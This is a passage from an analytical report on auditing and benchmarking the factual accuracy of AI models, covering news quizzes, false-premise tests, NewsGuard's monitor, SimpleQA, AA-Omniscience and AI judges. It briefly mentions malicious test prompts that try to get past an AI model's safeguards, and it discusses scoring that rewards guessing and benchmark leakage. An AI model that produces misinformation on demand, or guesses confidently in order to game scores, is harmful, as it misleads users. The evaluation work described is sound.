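The top scores are impressive for events that the BBC had reported only hours earlier, but the answer options helped considerably. On 6 April, the researchers put one day's questions to the systems both with and without the options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, a loss of 16 to 17 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11 points and GPT-4o mini about 22, but the systems' ranking did not change.

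Lucky guesses explain only part of the difference. If the systems had known 71% of the answers and guessed blindly among five options on the rest, they would have scored 71% + 29% / 5, or about 77%. The other ten points probably come from options that the systems could rule out or use to guide their searches.

The free-response failure rate of about 29% counts abstentions as well as false statements, although abstentions do much less harm. The researchers had three AI models grade the answers and instructed them to mark replies such as "I could not find..." as incorrect. All three graders agreed on 94.7% of the answers, but the researchers had not yet compared their verdicts with those of human graders.

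### When the BBC is the answer key

Suzgun and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched the detail in the BBC article, whatever source the system used. This makes marking simple, but it can penalise a reasonable answer. For example, the BBC wrote that the television series *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok 4 found the figures for each season, calculated an average of 4.95 million and chose "five million", which counted as an error.

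Cases like this complicate the study's best-known finding, that retrieval causes over 70% of errors. Three AI models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories. They attributed 38.8% to not finding relevant material and 32.7% to using a source that covered the same subject but gave different details. Some answers in the second group may have been true, or at least as well supported as the BBC's figure. All three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain.

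Another 9.2% of the errors were formatting errors. GPT-5 correctly explained that India's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, then gave the letter for a different ministry. A person reading the explanation would have learned the right answer. Without the formatting errors and the answers from differing sources, the overall error rate would fall from 11.9% to 6.9%. That figure is too low, because many of the differing details will have been wrong, but it shows how much the error rate depends on the answer key. An auditor could estimate how many of the disputed answers were false by checking a random sample against other evidence.

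Every system performed worst in Hindi. Excluding GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% in the other languages. The systems wrote fluent Hindi but often relied on English sources, and the site they cited most for Hindi questions was English Wikipedia. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, GPT-5 answered 10%, in line with English-language industry sources, while the BBC's Hindi article said 7%.

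Part of the gap may come from the test's design. BBC Hindi publishes more stories on local affairs, transport and education, and the systems did worse on these topics in every language. On education questions alone, they still did worse in Hindi than in the other languages. All the requests also came from servers in the United States, where a search engine might return more English pages than it would in India. Repeating the Hindi questions from an Indian server would show how much the location mattered.

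### The route to the models

The paper is inconsistent about what it tested. Its introduction says earlier research had not measured the products people use, which it describes as web interfaces with their own search and safety filters. Two of the researchers also call the systems "user-facing" in *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary for Stanford's AI institute, HAI. But the methods describe developer interfaces. The researchers list the models' programming names, set their randomness to zero where they could, and call all their requests API queries.

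They did use each company's own search tool, so the study is much closer to ordinary use than a test without search. It still left out whatever the apps add, such as hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues kept search mostly off when they measured the gap between apps and developer interfaces, so their figures may not apply to this study.

Suzgun and colleagues treat GPT-5's score of 85% as a finding about ChatGPT and its hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 that December, so the score may understate the accuracy ChatGPT's users were getting in February 2026.

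### Questions with a false premise

People often misremember the news, so Suzgun and colleagues also tested questions containing a mistake. Over four days, they changed one detail of a real event for each question and put 100 such questions in English to each of four systems. In one question, they wrote that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. In fact, it was his father, the civil rights leader, who had died. The correct answer was a sixth option, such as "none of the above".

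| System | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The same systems had scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions from those days. Their scores fell to between 19% and 70% on the altered ones, and the systems rank quite differently in the two columns. Claude noticed the mistake in 78 questions and chose the right option in 46, so in at least 32 cases it noticed the mistake but did not choose the right option.

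The researchers interpret this as a failure to recover the right answer after detecting the false premise, but the scoring may be partly responsible. The options in the Jackson question included the father's birth name, Jesse Louis Burns. An assistant that explained the mix-up and then chose that name would have failed the question, even though it had told the user everything they needed to know.

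The first column is therefore more useful to an auditor who wants to know how often assistants mislead people. In that column, GPT-5 accepted 64% of the false premises and Gemini 3 Pro accepted 20%. With 100 questions each, the margins of error are roughly eight to ten points, so chance could easily explain the gap between Gemini and Claude, but not the one between GPT-5 and Gemini. A better test would drop the options and have people judge whether each answer corrects the false premise.

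None of these figures measures how often assistants go wrong in ordinary use, because nobody knows how many real questions contain mistakes of this kind. The researchers call the results suggestive. An auditor could estimate how many do by having coders look for false premises in a sample of donated conversations.

### NewsGuard's monitor of false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tests assistants on falsehoods that are already in circulation. (It also sells testing and data to AI companies.) Each round uses ten claims from its catalogue of provably false ones, on politics, health, international affairs and companies. As NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* explains, analysts write three prompts for each claim:

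- A neutral prompt, from an "innocent user", asks whether the claim is true.
- A leading prompt assumes that it is true and asks for more details.
- A malicious prompt tries to make the assistant produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

That gives 30 answers per assistant. Analysts label each one as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer counts as misinformation if it repeats the claim as fact or with only a warning to be cautious.

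In January 2026, 11 assistants repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard retested the same 11 in May but gave no overall percentage in its public announcement.

The figure can change sharply between rounds. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the fail rate, which combines misinformation and non-responses, was 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July. The assistants are unlikely to have improved that much in a month, but a new set of claims could easily produce such a change because each claim accounts for a tenth of the result. If answers about the same claim have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect for 330 answers on ten claims is 1 + 32 × 0.1, or 4.2, and the margin of error around 28% is about ±10 points.

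The longer trend depends on how non-responses count. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Non-response | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim (the remainder) | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

The share of false answers nearly doubled, but assistants also declined to answer much less often. As a result, the share of debunks rose, and the combined fail rate, which counts both false answers and non-answers, fell from 49% to 35%. Among the answers that took a position, the false share rose by about a third. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let assistants answer questions they had previously avoided but also exposed them to unreliable sites. That is plausible, but the two rounds used different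 claims, so the comparison can't establish it.

NewsGuard usually publishes only the average for all the assistants. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* argues that the weaknesses are industry-wide and that naming the worst performer would distract from them. NewsGuard made an exception in September 2025, when its *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* gave individual scores for ten named assistants.

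Averages are harder to justify because the products behave differently. NewsGuard did name the products in its 2026 test of voice assistants, and Amazon's Alexa+ repeated none of the false claims under any of the three prompt types. An average over 11 products also gives a little-used one the same weight as ChatGPT. People choosing an assistant need the individual scores, and they need the margins of error too because each score is based on only 30 answers.

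### What a failure rate on false claims means

Some critics object that leading and malicious prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies that people with agendas really do use assistants this way, and that propagandists use them to produce false stories in bulk. Both points are fair, but readers are mistaken if they take the average across all prompts as the chance that an assistant will mislead them.

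Suppose an assistant repeats false claims in response to 6% of neutral prompts, 20% of leading ones and 58% of malicious ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 28%. Now suppose that of the real questions about these claims, 90% are neutral, 9% leading and 1% malicious. The failure rate becomes

0.90 × 6% + 0.09 × 20% + 0.01 × 58% = 7.8%.

Most questions have nothing to do with a false claim in circulation. If one in 100 does, and the assistant gets 4% of all the others wrong, its overall error rate is

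0.01 × 7.8% + 0.99 × 4% = 4.0%.

The same assistant therefore has a failure rate of 28% in the audit and an error rate of 4% in use. These inputs are invented, but any realistic ones would produce a large gap. Halving the assistant's failures on false claims would lower its overall error rate by only 0.04 percentage points, too little for a general audit to detect. But if people asked it a million questions a day, that improvement would prevent about 390 false answers daily, on subjects such as vaccines and wars.

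Like a crash test, a test on selected false claims can show which assistant handles the same claims best, whether malicious prompts get past safeguards that work on neutral ones, and whether an update fixed a known weakness. Each of these uses requires the auditor to publish results by assistant and prompt type, because an industry average hides the differences.

### Assistants compared with search engines

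People who don't ask an assistant about a rumour often use a search engine, so search engines' failure rate is a natural point of comparison. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a test of both by NPR and NewsGuard. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. One question, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", referred to a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. NPR put the questions to six assistants and four search engines.

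The assistants failed to challenge the narrative in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. The search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link gave false information. That rule favoured the search engines, but they still did worse. However, both figures come from the same 30 questions, so a few unusual narratives could account for much of the gap.

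The assistants debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time and failed 12 times. Around 30 answers did neither. Counting those as failures would have raised the failure rate from 7% to about 25%, so readers need to see this middle category before comparing the test with NewsGuard's monitor.

AI summaries at the top of search results did worse overall than ordinary links. Google's appeared for all but three questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context and links. It is right that the questions were rare, but this only limits how well the results apply to ordinary searches. The comparison between assistants and search engines remains valid for questions of this kind.

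The assistants' 7% is also far below the rates in Suzgun and colleagues' study, where systems accepted 20% to 64% of false premises. The two tests used different products and scoring, but the different questions probably also contributed to the gap. Journalists had often already debunked the propaganda, so an assistant that searched could find a correction, whereas no article had corrected the false premise that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died.

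Other research supports this explanation. In a study that Abu-Fadel also describes, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and his colleagues found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to refute, so their articles may not explain the whole difference.

What might reduce these failures depends on their cause. NewsGuard warns that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, and that this repetition has led AI models to reproduce the claims. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) conclude in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that assistants refer to Kremlin disinformation because of gaps in the available information rather than manipulation. Companies should concentrate on blocking such sites if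 NewsGuard is right, but publishing reliable information on neglected subjects would help more if the gaps are to blame. An auditor can contribute evidence about the cause by recording whether a correction to each claim was online when the assistant answered.

### Asking before and after a fact-check

Full Fact came close to doing this in a trial it reported in August 2026. From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their article, and again afterwards. Many of the claims concerned pictures and videos, such as an AI-generated photo of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight, which most of the models called real.

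Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months. Its list groups together models that made the same mistake, so the 39 entries cover 67 wrong answers. We can't calculate an error rate because the charity didn't report how many questions it had asked. If it had asked five models about 100 claims before publication, they would have given 500 answers, and the 60 wrong answers from that stage would make the error rate 12%. With 300 claims, the rate would be 4%.

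The repeated questions are the most valuable part of the design. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly after the article appeared, and some answers on other subjects cited Full Fact's work. Other errors persisted. Grok corrected one false statement about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. Other outlets may have published corrections in the same period, so an improvement isn't necessarily due to Full Fact unless the answer cites its article.

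OpenAI objected to the method, pointing out that Full Fact had used the developer interface and supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. The use of links is a serious objection for the visual claims, since a model that can't open a link may be guessing about an image it never received. Google complained that the Gemini models were out of date, which is fair for two of the three, but the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also made several of the errors.

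Google added that its own website "consistently debunked" the claims when the company retested them, but it ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when corrections were already online. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading for the same reason, and warns that anyone who repeats its audit later will probably get different answers. A fair retest would have needed to use new claims that nobody had publicly corrected, and to give the app and the developer interface the same question and image at the same time.

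## Factuality benchmarks from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers test factual accuracy with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with stored answers. A program runs the same questions through each model, and another model usually grades the replies. Most factuality benchmarks require short answers and test a model through the developer interface, without web search or an app's hidden instructions. They measure which facts a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't, whereas an audit measures the answers the public gets from a product.

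### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, when models had become too good at older sets such as TriviaQA. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how human annotators produced its 4,326 questions:

1. An annotator wrote a question with a single answer that would not change over time, and linked to a page that supported it. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was too loose, because both Chicago and the name of a law firm would be right. The annotator had to ask "which city" or "which company".
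2. The annotator read four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong.
3. ChatGPT looked for faults such as missing units, and annotators revised the questions it flagged.
4. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers dropped it if the two answers differed, or if the supporting pages all came from one website.

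ChatGPT also grades the answers. An answer is "correct" if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively. It is "not attempted" if it does neither, as in "I don't know." The researchers read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades.

Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions to estimate how many reference answers were wrong. The grader marked 56 of the annotator's answers as incorrect. Of these, 15 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the annotator's, who had given incomplete answers or misread a source. The other 28 were due to real faults in the benchmark, such as ambiguous questions and reputable sources that disagreed. Wei and colleagues therefore estimated the benchmark's error rate at around 3%. This could be too low, since the check would miss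 a mistake that all three annotators had copied from the same page, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

### What SimpleQA Verified repaired

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. The researchers, all at Google, found a lot of repetition in the original set, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled each other, which left 2,664. They then dropped 809 whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their pages, and balanced the topics and answer types, because a third of the original answers were dates. These steps left 1,218 questions before the final cut to 1,000.

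Of those, Haas and colleagues removed 145, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. This is four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. Stricter checking may explain some of the difference, but the way they chose questions probably contributed. When Haas and colleagues had to pick one of several similar questions, they preferred one that three leading models had all got wrong. A question with a wrong reference answer is very likely to meet that criterion, because correct answers to it are marked wrong.

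Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and three models all fail 30% of the sound questions and every faulty one. Among the questions that all three fail, the share with a wrong reference answer is

3 / (3 + 0.30 × 97) = 9%.

So a designer who keeps only the hard questions also concentrates the benchmark's own mistakes, and needs to recheck the reference answers after filtering.

Haas and colleagues also replaced many exact figures with acceptable ranges. The original grading rules had marked a model wrong for saying that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, because the reference figure was 8,282. The new rules accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

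These repairs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, although the model had not changed. The researchers then removed 73 questions that leading models had all answered correctly, to leave more room for improvement, and the score fell to 55.6. The model had scored 55.1 on the original SimpleQA. Such a score depends on how hard the designers made the test, so it doesn't measure the share of facts a model gets right in ordinary use.

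### When guessing pays

Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and −*k* points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *q* of being right can expect *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points from answering. This is more than zero if

*q* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If there is no penalty for a wrong answer, any guess is worth making. If a wrong answer loses one point, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%, and if it loses nine points, only when confidence is above 90%.

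Most benchmarks report only the share of correct answers, so they penalise a wrong answer no more than an abstention. In 2025 Adam Kalai and his colleagues blamed this for much of the false information that models produce. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument that such scoring rewards guessing over abstention and so reinforces overconfidence in the later stages of training. The incentive exists, but its effect depends on how much developers train their models to improve these scores.

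SimpleQA's main score reduces the incentive without removing it. It is the F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *t* the share attempted, this simplifies to

F = 2*c* / (1 + *t*).

Attempting one more question tends to raise a model's F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current score. A model with an F-score of 28% therefore gains from any guess with more than a 14% chance of success. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this loophole, which Kalai pointed out to them, and suggest an explicit penalty for wrong answers as an alternative.

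Applying a one-point penalty to Haas and colleagues' results changes the picture considerably:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | +11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 | +7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 34.9 | −28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | +2.9 |

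GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Claude Opus 4 but gave nearly four times as many false answers. If Claude had guessed on every question it skipped and got 20% of those right, its F-score would have risen from 28 to 32, and its share of false answers from 16% to 68%.

### AA-Omniscience and its two kinds of leader

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues used software to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They filtered out questions that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. They told each model to answer only if it was confident.

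The benchmark's net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but answered about 49% of the questions wrongly.

Models have improved quickly since then. By April 2026 the best accuracy was 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. In October the company replaced the test with a 3,000-question version. According to its methodology, it dropped questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so a graph that joined the two versions would wrongly show models getting worse.

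At the start of November 2026, a different model led on each of the benchmark's three measures, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate" (4%).

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, which include partly correct answers and abstentions. Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 68% of all questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22%. Dividing that 22% by the 32% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. The same arithmetic with Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% gives about 59% correct and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had a very low hallucination rate but was not among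 the top three on net score, so it can have answered at most about half of the questions correctly.

Which of the first two models is better depends on how much a false answer costs:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any confidence | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 9 | 90% | about 18 | about −130 |

The two models score equally when the penalty for a wrong answer is a little over half a point. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Claude, since it gives more right ones. Someone asking about a tax deadline would do better with a model that is wrong on 5% of questions than with one that is wrong on 22%. The bottom row is hypothetical, because either model might abstain more often if told that errors carried a nine-point penalty. If auditors publish how many questions each model answered correctly,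 answered wrongly and left unanswered, readers can apply their own penalty.

### FACTS and longer answers

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test short factual answers, but assistants usually write several paragraphs. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also gives accurate long ones. One reason to doubt it is that a long answer requires the model to choose which facts to include and combine them correctly.

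Google's broader FACTS suite, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), averages the results of four tests, which cover recall, web search, questions about images, and answers based on a supplied document. For the recall test, the researchers collected questions that reflect the interests of many users, which should make them less obscure than SimpleQA's. They kept only questions that were still difficult for models and whose answers Wikipedia supported.

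Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated summary for journalists, reports that the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time. The researchers deliberately removed many questions that models answer well, so this figure doesn't describe how often models err on ordinary questions.

The document test is the part of FACTS closest to how people use assistants. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks models for long answers that follow the user's request and stay within the document provided. This measures faithfulness to a source rather than truth. Copilot's statement that NATO has 30 members, which it took from an outdated article, would pass if that article were the document.

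### A benchmark from gov.uk

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) introduces CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 question-and-answer pairs about government information, a subject where wrong answers can do real harm. A language model wrote the pairs from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website. The questions are written as if by invented people of different ages, incomes and levels of education, and imitate the style of Reddit posts.

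In a first round, the researchers tested 11 models without search. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into claims and compared them with the facts in the expected answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of claims that the expected answer supports with how many of the expected answer's facts the tested model covered.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Abstentions | Extra claims per answer |
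|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

ChatGPT 5.2 had the highest median in this table but a lower mean than three other models, which indicates that most of its answers were very good and some were very poor. Majithia and colleagues rightly consider this spread a serious problem for public services. The models almost never declined to answer, even though the researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it only corrected a mistaken assumption in the question.

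The scores are hard to convert into an error rate because a true claim that doesn't appear in the expected answer lowers the score as a false one does, and because the grader may have been too generous. For Claude to average 0.87, the grader must have found support for at least 77% of its claims on average, even though its answers contained about 17 more claims than the expected ones. If an expected answer had ten facts, those ten would have to support around 21 claims. Claude may have repeated itself or the software may have split its sentences very finely, but the grader could also have approved claims that the expected answer did not contain. The researchers compared a sample of 100 outputs with human judgments and describe the alignment as strong, but give no figure for agreement on these verdicts.

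Llama's second place in the table deserves particular caution because it is a small model and it graded its own answers, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated its score.

The reference answers also go out of date. Majithia and colleagues expect this to begin almost immediately after release and plan regular updates. Between updates, a model with search could lose points for reporting a new benefit rate it found on gov.uk.

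### Selection, leakage and search

SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and the recall part of FACTS all favour questions that some earlier model got wrong. This keeps a test useful for comparing strong models but can bias it against the models used to filter the questions. Wei and colleagues checked for this bias by testing Claude on questions chosen because OpenAI's models had failed them, and Claude did badly too.

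Haas and colleagues' results are less reassuring. Three models did significantly worse on their version than on the original. One was GPT-4o, which they had used as a filter, and the other two were successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they had also used. The third filter was Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its successor Gemini 2.5 Pro did not lose ground, so filtering may not be the whole explanation. (Google's researchers made a test that Google's model then won, but it also led on OpenAI's original.)

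Published questions can also leak into the training data of later models, which may then reproduce the reference answers without being any more accurate on the subject in general. Artificial Analysis removed all 600 questions it had published from the first version of its benchmark. It publishes some of the new version's questions too. At launch, before those questions had much time to leak, the average difference in net score between public and private questions was only 0.2 points across 86 models. The two sets were therefore about equally hard, so a gap that opened up later would be good evidence of leakage.

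Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its broader index of AI ability in September and likewise gave more weight to unpublished questions to prevent gaming. But outsiders can't check the reference answers in a secret test, and a tester who uses the developer interface still has to send the questions to the developer's servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial of cryptographically secure environments, intended to build trust in benchmarks with proprietary contents.

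Haas and colleagues found that models with tools performed almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so the benchmark can't distinguish between products that search the web. Jackson and colleagues argue that recall still matters, because a model that doesn't recognise an abbreviation or technical term will search for the wrong thing. That is a good reason to measure recall, but measuring it can't replace testing the product. Systems with search still made many mistakes on Suzgun and colleagues' questions about the day's news.

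These benchmarks are also limited in language and subject. AA-Omniscience belongs to a suite that Artificial Analysis describes as primarily English-language, and CitizenQuery-UK covers only English, although gov.uk is available in Welsh too. The recall part of FACTS excludes any fact that Wikipedia doesn't support. None of these tests would have detected the poor results in Hindi that Suzgun and colleagues found.

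The underlying issue is *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures the general quality it is meant to measure. SimpleQA measures recall of obscure facts fairly well, but its score is not a measure of an assistant's accuracy. Even the same questions can give a different result in the app, as Wang and colleagues found with AA-Omniscience.

A good average score can also hide unreliable answers to easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a benchmark of 544 elementary prompts. Most test skills such as counting and reading images rather than factual knowledge, but the benchmark's design would suit factual questions too. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran them repeatedly on 18 models.

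The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants. The researchers built each family of variants around a prompt that at least one model had failed, so the figure is not typical of easy prompts. Still, a factual audit could score questions the same way, counting an assistant as reliable on a voting deadline only if it gives the right date every time and for every ordinary wording.

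### What benchmarks do better than audits

Benchmarks are easy to repeat. Jackson and colleagues ran their full set of questions ten times on a sample of models and found that the scores barely changed. An auditor who relies on human reviewers could rarely afford that many repetitions. Benchmarks also give every model the same questions and grader, which allows precise paired comparisons that are difficult to make in a small audit.

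Open benchmarks are also easier to correct. Haas and colleagues could find the Colombian municipalities and the conflicting sources only because OpenAI had published its questions and answers. Few of the audits of news answers can be checked this way.

An auditor could use a benchmark to decide when to repeat the expensive human checks. Suppose the auditor asks an assistant the same 1,000 questions every week, and chance alone changes the grade of about 5% of the answers between runs, as in the apps that Wang and colleagues tested. A change of more than about 1.4 percentage points in the score would be a reasonable sign that the company had updated the product, although a change that large would also happen by chance about once in twenty weeks.

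## Checking answers claim by claim with AI judges

A benchmark's stored answers are no help with a long answer about this week's news, which may contain 15 claims that nobody has written down in advance. People can check each claim, but only slowly, so many researchers now give the job to AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that make sense on their own, so that "he resigned in January" names the person and the year.
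2. Discard anything that evidence can't settle, such as opinions and advice.
3. Search for evidence about each remaining claim.
4. Label the claim, for example as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
5. Combine the labels into a score, such as the share of false claims or the share of answers with at least one.

The procedure became popular with FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It split biographies written by language models into short facts and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. In 2024, SAFE extended the method to other subjects by replacing Wikipedia with Google searches. VeriScore, from the same year, aimed to extract only verifiable claims.

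### How splitting changes the score

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, use the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" to show that the number of errors found depends on how a program splits a sentence into claims. Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. If the program splits the sentence into "French mathematician" and "philosopher and food critic", both claims are false. If it separates all four attributes, two of the four are false. If it extracts only "mathematician", it finds no error.

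Wanner and colleagues ran FActScore on the same biographies with several methods of splitting text into claims. GPT-4's biographies scored between 51.1% and 56.1% when a language model did the splitting, and 35.6% when a grammatical parser did most of it. The parser often produced claims that were not in the text, such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. With the parser, GPT-4 also fell from first place to third among the 12 models tested.

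Newer splitters make few mistakes of that kind. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims and found that one misrepresented the answer and three other claims were missing. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, split 11 of 120 passages imperfectly, but correcting the splits hardly changed the scores. However, faithful splits can still differ in how finely they divide an answer. Wanner and colleagues' methods produced from 36 to 78 claims per GPT-4 biography, so error rates per claim are comparable only between audits that split answers the same way.

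Obvious or repeated claims can also inflate a score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography could score 100% by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They found that models trained to write this way could exceed 80% while conveying almost nothing. To prevent this, they use a filter that drops any claim already implied by another and gives little weight to claims that are obvious for the subject.

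### NewsBench

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tests answers about political news using AI judges that apply rules written by experts. About half of its 3,135 prompts come from places where people discuss politics online, such as Reddit, and experts or software produced the rest. The researchers replace around 500 prompts each month to keep up with events.

Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set most of the standards and settled disputes, while subject specialists applied the standards to answers. For claim checking, specialists with fact-checking experience led the work on the rules. The researchers then revised the AI judges' instructions until the judges' labels came close to the experts', and tested the judges on new items.

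| Decision | Agreement between experts (alpha) | AI judge against experts (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Whether a claim is true | 0.39 | 0.69 |

For each label, F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's uses of the label that the experts confirmed, and recall, the share of the experts' uses that the judge matched. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 averages it over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 20% of claims are false, a judge that calls every claim true gets a macro F1 of 0.44, so 0.69 is better than that but far from perfect.

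The experts' low agreement on truth came mostly from differences in strictness. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could know the same facts and disagree about whether they justify "most". Under the rules, experts were to label a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and to label ambiguous claims true. This keeps assistants from being unfairly accused of errors, but it also lowers the measured error rate. For example, ChatGPT's figures for Chinese exports, which a Swiss journalist could neither confirm nor refute, would count as true.

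Wilde and colleagues used the judges to test four models in May 2026:

| Model | Claims judged false | Claims per answer | Answers with a false claim | Source quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85% | 13.9 | 8.9% | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.07% | 11.5 | 24.6% | 78.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.62% | 19.0 | 42.9% | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.30% | 17.0 | 41.1% | 81.5 |

Claude had the highest share of false claims, but Grok had slightly more answers with at least one, partly because its answers were longer. Claude also cited the best sources, so citing good sources doesn't guarantee accurate claims. The researchers used the developer interface with web search, high reasoning settings and their own system prompt, so the figures may not match what people see in the apps.

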